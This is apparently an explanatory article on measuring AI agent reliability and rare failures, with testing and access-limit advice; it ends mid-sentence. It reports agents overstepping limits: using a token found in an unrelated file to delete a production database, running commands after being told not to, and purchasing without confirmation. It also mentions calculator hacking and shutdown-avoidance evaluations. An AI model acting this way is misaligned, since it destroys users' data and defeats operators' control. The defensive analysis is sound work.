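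Recent models are clearly better calibrated, meaning they estimate more accurately how often they succeed, and Anthropic's models improved the most. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and got worse in some of the newest models.

The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. For most models, setting aside the least confident results raised accuracy no more than setting aside results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, where the trend was worse, most models' confidence ratings were somewhat useful. The τ-bench figures also depend on very few failures. An agent that fails a fifth of its runs has about 26 failures to rank, possibly from only five or six tasks.

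Ratings of this kind come too late to prevent an irreversible action, because the agent gives them after finishing the task. If an agent deletes a database and then reports 30 percent confidence, its operator knows to check, but the database is already gone. Asking for a rating before each risky step would be more useful, but good ratings after a task don't guarantee good ones before it, because a finished task gives the agent error messages and a customer's reactions to go by.

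Self-assessment also tends to miss systematic mistakes. An agent that believes "archive" means "delete" will carry out the deletion without any errors and have no reason to doubt the result. An observer who saw the agent make this mistake last week can easily forecast it. The agent's behavior is then quite predictable in the broader sense used here, although its own confidence ratings don't help anyone foresee the mistake.

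Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because other methods cost more or require access that users of hosted models seldom have. Those methods use a second model as a judge, train a separate predictor on labeled runs, or read the model's internal probabilities.

### Is reliability just another word for ability?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they consider current agents far from perfect accuracy and expect harder benchmarks to keep it out of reach. Until agents reach it, they argue, two equally accurate agents can still differ in how easily their developers can find and fix the failures.

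This answer holds for hard tasks but has become weaker for routine ones. If an agent succeeds in 97.8 percent of its attempts, as one coding agent mentioned earlier did, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.91, so the measure can barely distinguish between agents this reliable. Such agents can still differ in how much damage they do in the remaining 2.2 percent of attempts, which neither accuracy nor consistency measures.

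The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that always follows the same plan may adapt badly when the plan fails. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. That is sensible, but then a single overall score means different things in different applications.

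### Voting over repeated runs

If an agent's failures are partly random, an operator can reduce them by running the agent several times and taking the most common answer. The two agents from the beginning both succeed 80 percent of the time. For the agent that has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, a majority vote over five runs gives the right answer 94 percent of the time. The other agent always fails the same twenty tasks, so all five runs fail on those tasks and its success rate stays at 80 percent.

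Voting can even lower accuracy. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 percent of the time, a majority of five runs is correct 32 percent of the time. With more votes, the result gets closer to always being the agent's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, the vote will almost always be wrong too, much as it would be under greedy decoding.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging, a method related to voting. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each with a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As expected from theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the model in the first table that guesses among four options, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.02 and leave the squared bias at 0.75.

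Using several different models can help with mistakes that only one of them makes. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that models often share training data and make the same errors, so five models may help much less than they would if their errors were independent.

Voting is harder to apply to an agent's actions than to answers. Five complete runs on a live system would carry out five sets of actions, and if one run deleted the customer database, a vote among the five would not undo the deletion. Hägele and colleagues also argue that averaging is impractical where nobody can reset the state of the world.

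The scaffold could instead ask the model for five proposed commands at the same step and run only the one that wins a majority vote. In the earlier backup example, the agent proposes deleting the backups 3 percent of the time in context A and 51 percent of the time in context B. If the proposals are independent samples, the vote cuts the chance of deletion in context A to about 0.03 percent but raises it slightly in context B, to 52 percent. If the scaffold deletes the backups only when all five proposals call for it, the chance in context B falls to 3.5 percent.

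Even a unanimous vote guards only against randomness in that step. If the agent opened the wrong customer's account ten steps earlier, all five proposals will concern the wrong customer. And if it took "archive" to mean "delete", all five will be deletions.

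## How many clean test runs are enough?

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a harmful deletion may still delete something important in live use. A clean record rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the cutoff.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on every run, independently of the other runs. The chance that all n test runs are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, the agent will almost never complete 300 clean runs. If p is 0.1 percent, it will do so 74 percent of the time. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95 percent upper bound, solves the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

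p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a success rate of 99.999 percent and points out that estimating such a low failure rate precisely takes a prohibitive amount of computation. By the formula above, showing that a system succeeds that often would take about 300,000 runs, even if none of them failed.

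The 95 percent confidence level means an agent that fails more than 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 300 clean runs. The probability that an agent with 300 clean runs fails less than 1 percent of the time also depends on how plausible higher failure rates were before the test, so it may not be 95 percent.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the failure rate, which could be far lower. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Both the original model and a version with extra security training typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred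 thousand attempts.

### From test runs to live tasks

Even a low failure rate can cause failures if an agent handles many tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of failing at least once in a thousand tasks. The same agent would finish a 300-run test with no failures about three times out of four.

An operator might want the chance of any failure in 1,000 live tasks to be at most 5 percent. The failure rate then has to be below about 1 in 19,500, and ruling out higher rates takes about 58,000 clean runs, or 58 test runs for every live task. The ratio is nearly the same for any large number of tasks. Few operators can test on that scale, so they also have to limit what the agent can delete or spend.

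One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent. If the developers then fix the fault, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different agent. Repeating the 300-run test until it comes out clean isn't valid, because an agent with a 1 percent failure rate has only a 5 percent chance of passing any one test but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14.

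The bound also covers only failures the grader detects. If the grader misses half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 percent.

### Thirty tasks repeated ten times

The formula assumes that every run is an independent draw from the work the agent will do. Thirty tasks repeated ten times give 300 runs but only 30 different tasks. If the agent has the same small chance of failing on every task, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. If it always fails on some tasks and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 9.5 percent, the same as for 30 runs.

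The correction for clustered errors described earlier doesn't work here because it requires the correlation between repeats of a task, which testers can't estimate from results that never vary. The safe choice is to count tasks instead of runs. This can't make the upper bound too low, because extra repeats can only reduce the chance of a clean record. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 300 runs across 100 exercises. Counting exercises gives a cautious upper bound of 3 percent, while counting runs would give 1 percent.

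A small change in wording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For one request, the model Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the riskiest rewording. A tester who sent the original wording 10,000 times would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

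Repeating runs at temperature zero adds even less, because an agent that decodes greedily will hardly ever take an action with a 3 percent probability, no matter how many times the tester repeats the run.

Angell and colleagues also gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of requests, but at least one sampled answer was harmful for 74 percent. Across the models, sampling raised the share of requests with a harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60. These results are counts of real outputs, while the figures from Joshi and colleagues appear to be simulated. Both sets of figures measure how many requests carry some risk, not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

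### The tests have to match the deployment

The p in the formula is an average over the situations the tester drew tasks from. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 clean runs on private folders, and 1 percent of its live tasks then involve shared folders, where it fails half the time. Its live failure rate is 0.5 percent, 50 times the bound from the test. The bound is still correct for private folders, but it doesn't apply to shared ones.

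*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. The estimates vary substantially with the method of generating the prompts. The paper presents its results as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

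The tests also have to use the same sampling settings, model version and tools as the real deployment, since changing any of them can change the failure rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, shows how much a mismatch can matter. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the team measured the same behaviors in live conversations.

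Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that the team calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the team reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Differences between the test environment and the live service explained most of the largest errors. If the environments had matched perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator who tests on realistic requests but with simplified tools could still get a misleading failure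 rate.

### Elicitation probability

Counting clean runs treats a run that nearly ended in a deletion the same as one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test input by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output for that input shows a given behavior. In the earlier backup example, the elicitation probability of deletion was 3 percent in context A and 51 percent in context B.

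The most direct way to measure how likely a model is to produce harmful output is to sample many outputs and count the harmful ones. Calculating the probability of one specific harmful text takes less compute, since it needs only a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording with the same meaning. Jones and colleagues mostly used the second method and checked some of their results by sampling.

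If n live inputs have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities often contribute most of this risk, and a small test is unlikely to include them. The team therefore uses the highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest one among the live inputs.

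### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test inputs.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About 1 input in m scores as high as the highest, 2 in m as high as the second highest, and so on.
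4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points, where S is the share of inputs that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of live inputs. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale has a simple meaning. If we write the highest probability as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides the exponent by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 900 inputs, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest, which about 1 input in 90 reaches, is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast assumes that it will continue to shrink at that rate:

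| Number of inputs | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 900 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 9,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 90,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

With one run per input, this test would almost certainly have been clean. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.33 percent on the average failure rate, and nothing in the results would have shown that some live input might fail one time in 60.

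Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues argue informally that the scores should follow this shape, then rely on experiments.

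### How accurate are the forecasts?

In the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The team used small samples of these prompts as tests and larger samples as simulated deployments. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 would meet this standard if the true value were anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72 percent of forecasts met it, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

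The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk, but 34 percent of its forecasts were too low and made the model look safer than it was. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

These results all concern the probability of one specific text. The team also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts and were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above one half but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

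The experiment closest to agents used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The team varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. The team cautions that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations, and the UK AI Security Institute's replay of Claude Mythos 5 showed that answers and actions can differ greatly.

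### When the line misses the worst inputs

A line through ten points is sensitive to which inputs are in the test, and the trend may change beyond the tested range. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users start to behave differently.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem when they applied the method to real user messages labeled as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

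Their analysis identifies three sources of error. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the true trend can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous source is a rare kind of input that behaves differently from the rest. If 1 live input in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 900 inputs has a 9 percent chance of including one, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary inputs, and a better fit can't correct the error.

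Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They trained a small language model so that its highest risk scores would follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the risk of a leak. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no leaks when they checked complete replies from two larger trained models, but other uses of the method would need similar checks.

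### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach is to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested an early version on very small models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token, given random inputs. Wu and Hilton ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these events even once.

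Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling, which favors inputs that are likely to produce the rare token, then gives each input less weight the more it was favored. Methods that extrapolated from the model's scores did worse but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an actual failure, which is sometimes impossible. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the same reason for wanting methods that don't depend on finding a bad input.

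Wu and Hilton measured how often a random input triggers a fixed response, whereas an elicitation probability concerns random outputs for a fixed input. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to elicitation probabilities. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, sampled from that version, and weighted every harmful answer by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

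If the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the real model to write a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the team could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 samples would have only a 5 percent chance of including an answer that rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

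Reichherzer and colleagues developed a variant for models with extra safety training. They compare token probabilities before and after that training, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures are common. They use about 1,000 labeled outputs to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes, then extrapolate back to the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* similarly mixes a model with a less safe version of it.

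These methods work best if the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely altered models can imitate genuine failures. They generated a billion short responses with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched them for simple features such as a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them 21 tasks, with real examples of every behavior and behavior rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

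No method produced outputs close to the real examples with few model runs. Prompts that asked for the behavior needed few runs, but their outputs differed greatly from the real examples, and searching longer for a good prompt stopped helping at around 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples caught up with prompting only after about a million runs, most of which went into finding the examples. In one task, the real responses explained an idiom and swore in passing, while a model with altered internal values produced gibberish. Methods whose outputs were closer to the real examples also gave more accurate failure rates.

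### What this means for agents

Most of these experiments used single replies, and applying the methods to whole agent runs is harder. Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could cover several turns by multiplying the weights from each turn, but leave this to future work. Over many steps, these products can vary so much between runs that a few runs determine the estimate. In *PosteriorBench*, every method did worse on longer responses with more complicated behaviors.

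Work from 2026 on agents themselves is limited. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the Gumbel-tail forecast to an agent that moves through a grid and avoids traps, but the agent is a small network, not a language model. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) runs multi-step language model agents, scores the risk of each step, and plots how high the rarest scores are. It uses these plots to show that a safety measure reduces the worst risks, not to forecast failures in deployment. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for OpenAI's internal agents, but their main forecasts cover only ChatGPT conversations.

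Operators can still estimate how likely a given behavior is at a single step of an agent's run. Suppose a team has logs of 200 steps at which its agent could have deleted something. For each step, the team gives the model the recorded prompt 100 times, with the same settings it uses in production, and counts how often it proposes a deletion, without executing any commands. This takes 20,000 short model calls instead of 20,000 complete runs. If one of the prompts has a 3 percent chance of producing a harmful deletion, 100 calls have a 95 percent chance of revealing it, compared with 3 percent for a single call. The test can't show how the agent behaves in situations that no recorded run has reached.

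## What should be tested and limited before an agent may delete or overwrite?

Tests can show how often an agent tries to delete or overwrite the wrong thing, and operators can limit how much damage a single wrong command does. Reported incidents suggest which mistakes to test for and which limits would have helped.

### Four reported incidents

In July 2025, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues list the assistant among several agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but then failed in use. The assistant might have obeyed the instruction in another run, but we can't tell how likely that was from one run.

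*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted his company's production database in April 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. When a login credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single delete command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume and the production database on it.

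More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest remaining copy was three months old. But writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered the database. Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion.

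A different random draw could well have avoided this loss. Several choices had to go wrong in a row, and at any of them the agent could have asked Crane about the credential. But the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it had misread its situation, and by the last step it had no reason to hesitate. A model's explanations after the event are weak evidence, so it remains unknown how much luck and misreading each contributed.

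In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. The script also damaged the local record of earlier versions, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

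The story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of files.

Chance may have influenced how the agent wrote the script, and another run might have used a deletion method that removes a junction without following it. Once written, however, the script would have followed the same 614 junctions each time it ran on the same folders. The agent completed most of its other tasks, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, so this failure would have been hard to predict from its usual success rate.

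The fourth incident probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about an AI agent (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). It then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the series again, and the premiere moved to 2027.

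### The right command on the wrong target

Two more cases from the summer of 2026 resemble the junction deletion. In the first, which Antipov described in an earlier article, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, and named the live database as the "shadow" database. Prisma empties a shadow database before using it, so the command reset all 22 tables. Most of the data was recovered from backups and other sources. In the second, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

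| Case | What the agent apparently assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleting the volume would affect only staging | The volume held the production database |
| Prisma reset | The database was disposable | It was the website's live database |
| Junctions | The folders in the old copy belonged to it | 614 of them led elsewhere on the disk |
| Home directory | The folder was a temporary backup | It held the user's own files |

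In each case the command worked normally, but the agent had misidentified its target. Tests should therefore include many situations where the target is easy to misidentify.

Incidents can suggest causes but can't give failure rates. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use incident stories only to classify causes, because the stories don't record how much agents were used overall. For example, nobody knows how many times agents encountered a mismatched credential in 2026 and asked about it. Pan and colleagues want public registries to record exposure too, such as hours of work or number of tool calls.

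Benchmarks record how many runs were checked, but usually there are too few to estimate the rate of severe failures precisely. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked for four kinds of violation, including unauthorized booking changes. They ran each agent five times on each of 26 tasks, for a total of 130 runs per agent. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in those runs could still have a rate as high as 2.3 percent, or 11 percent if we cautiously count tasks instead of runs.

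### Recording deletions instead of executing them

Testers can check whether an agent would delete the wrong thing by replacing each destructive tool with a stand-in that records the call and returns a plausible answer without executing it. Later tool outputs must also reflect the simulated changes. If the agent deletes a folder that still appears in the next listing, it may try a stronger command or infer that it is being tested, and either would distort the result.

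Testers need to simulate more than the agent's official tools. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume by sending a web request from the command line, not by using a dedicated deletion tool, and it authorized the request with a token it had found in a file. The test environment should therefore intercept every outgoing request and every change to a file. Testers can also leave a fake production token in an unrelated file and record whether the agent uses it.

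Intercepting every tool call would still have missed the junction problem, because the call only ran a cleanup script. Testers need to run scripts in a disposable copy of the system, where they can actually delete things. The copy must reproduce the original's awkward features, such as junctions, but its junctions must lead only to other parts of the copy. A mistake in this setup can destroy real data. One developer lost a 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of deletion safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

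Testers should count attempted destructive calls as well as actual damage. If an agent tries to delete production data in 6 of 300 runs and every attempt fails because the test token has expired, the damage rate is zero but the attempt rate is 2 percent. With a valid token, those attempts would have deleted data. Rabanser and colleagues likewise count a broken rule even when it causes no harm. In their example, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the customer, but an agent that skips the check could also accept someone who had guessed the reference.

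The test has to use the same temperature, model version, scaffold and tools as the planned deployment. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing at temperature zero, as they did, may overstate how reliable agents are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Varying the test situation matters more than repeating it. The incidents suggest testing with a credential that stops working halfway through, a staging volume and a production volume with similar names, a folder full of links, and a script that fails and may lead the agent to write its own. Some tasks should require a deletion, since an agent that never deletes anything would otherwise get a perfect score. Others should use nearly the same words but require no deletion, such as "list the old backups".

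### Restarting from a near miss

A near miss is a run in which the agent came close to a destructive action, for example by searching for a production token or by issuing a delete command that the scaffold blocked. Testers can restore the environment and the agent's history to a point just before the near miss, run the agent from there a hundred times, and count the runs in which it attempts the deletion.

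Restarts at several points can separate bad luck from misreading. Imagine a case like the one at PocketOS, with these invented results:

| Restart point | Continuations that attempt the deletion |
|---|---|
| Just after the credential fails | 4 of 100 |
| After the agent has planned to delete the volume | 60 of 100 |
| After it has found a token | 95 of 100 |

Here, sampling again would probably have avoided the loss at the start of the run but not at the end. The developers would know that the plan is the turning point. They could tell the agent to report failed credentials instead of repairing them, then repeat the restarts to see whether the 4 percent falls. If the first row had also been 95 of 100, the agent would be misreading the credential error, and rerunning the task would be pointless. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, which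 resembles the last row.

Restarts work only if testers can also restore the environment, including files, tokens and database state. This is a practical reason to take snapshots during a pilot even when nothing has gone wrong.

Test results also go out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues want developers to document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest the parts it affects. This includes changes that the operator didn't make. In the 700-gigabyte case, a safety mechanism had automatically switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that the switch may have contributed. If a provider can switch to a fallback model, the operator should test that model too.

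### Narrow credentials and separate production access

PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that every one was "effectively root", with access to everything. Abdelwahab disagrees. Railway says customers could choose tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and could limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

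A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion. But these three kinds of token restrict where the holder can act, not which operations they can perform, so a token for managing domains in production could apparently still have deleted a production volume. Crane therefore asks for tokens that providers can also restrict by operation. Railway's login system for outside applications comes closer to this, since the user grants specific permissions.

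Written rules may not stop an agent from deleting data, so its access token should also be restricted. Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, and the agent quoted one of them after breaking it. Pan and colleagues recommend that organizations describe an agent's duties as carefully as those of a junior operator but restrict its access as if it were "an untrusted service account". Separate programs should enforce these restrictions so that the agent cannot waive them.

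If production had been separate from the agent's workspace, the Prisma reset would have emptied only a test database. On a personal computer, a sandbox offers similar protection by limiting which files a command can change. The sandbox must check each file's actual location, because a path through a junction can appear to stay inside the permitted folder but lead outside it. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox requires WSL2, a Linux layer, to work on Windows.

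### Dry runs and delayed deletion

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. In the junction case, a list of 55,550 files for a copy that contained 7,332 would have been an obvious warning. A program could automatically refuse any deletion much larger than expected. But a script an agent has just written has a dry-run mode only if the agent included one, and that mode may contain the same error as the rest of the script. Command names can also be misleading. The Prisma command that emptied the live database was `migrate diff`, which sounds as if it only compares two things.

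Railway has a related feature called staged changes, which holds proposed changes for review until somebody applies them. One customer, danniel-porto, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, believed that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database. The support bot replied that the screenshots showed a staged deletion that had been discarded, so the data was still there. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent, asked only to analyze a connection error, deleted a database and its disk and left an empty one. This complaint is harder to reconcile with staged changes, but the thread contains no investigation, so it doesn't establish whether the deletion took effect.

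Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only later. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, which an agent was most likely to use, erased volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Such a delay helps only if somebody notices in time and the loss counts as a deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing tables inside a database while the volume itself stayed in place. Someone replied that Railway can do nothing without backups. Delaying deletions doesn't protect against overwriting either, because the file still exists with the wrong contents. Keeping earlier versions of each file does.

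### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup is independent if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. In the junction case, the project's version history would normally have allowed a recovery, but it was in a folder that the script also reached. At PocketOS, the customer's backups disappeared along with the volume, and the data was recovered only because Railway had copies elsewhere. The agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to delete or overwrite backups.

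In its documentation, Railway advises customers with production databases to use three layers of backup: scheduled copies of the volume, a log that can restore the database to a chosen moment, and separate exports that the customer controls. The exports are the easiest layer to test. Restoring from a daily copy can lose up to a day's changes. Railway keeps daily copies for only six days, so if nobody notices an overwrite for a week, the original data may survive only in an older weekly or monthly copy.

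Backups need to be tested because they can fail, as TV4's did when the company lost a series. An operator can test a backup by restoring it to a spare system and comparing the result with the original.

### What a person can and cannot approve

Many agents ask a person to confirm risky commands, but this protects nothing if the agent can get around it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Crane cites a December 2025 bug in Cursor's planning mode, in which the agent acknowledged a user's instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a reply to a text message.

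Even an enforced confirmation helps only if the person can see the mistake. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, the Prisma command looked like a comparison, and a request to run the cleanup script would have looked like routine housekeeping, so a careful reviewer could have approved all three. A useful request shows the consequences by stating the target's name, whether it is in production, how many files or records will change, and when somebody last tested the backup.

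Frequent requests make the problem worse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is destructive. The reviewer sees a destructive request about once every 50 days, and spending ten seconds on each request takes 33 minutes a day. If only two irreversible actions a day require approval, the reviewer can spend 15 minutes on each in about the same total time. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the human causes of AI failures, and long runs of harmless requests are likely to encourage it.

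### Recovery compared with a tenfold lower failure rate

The expected yearly loss from destructive errors is

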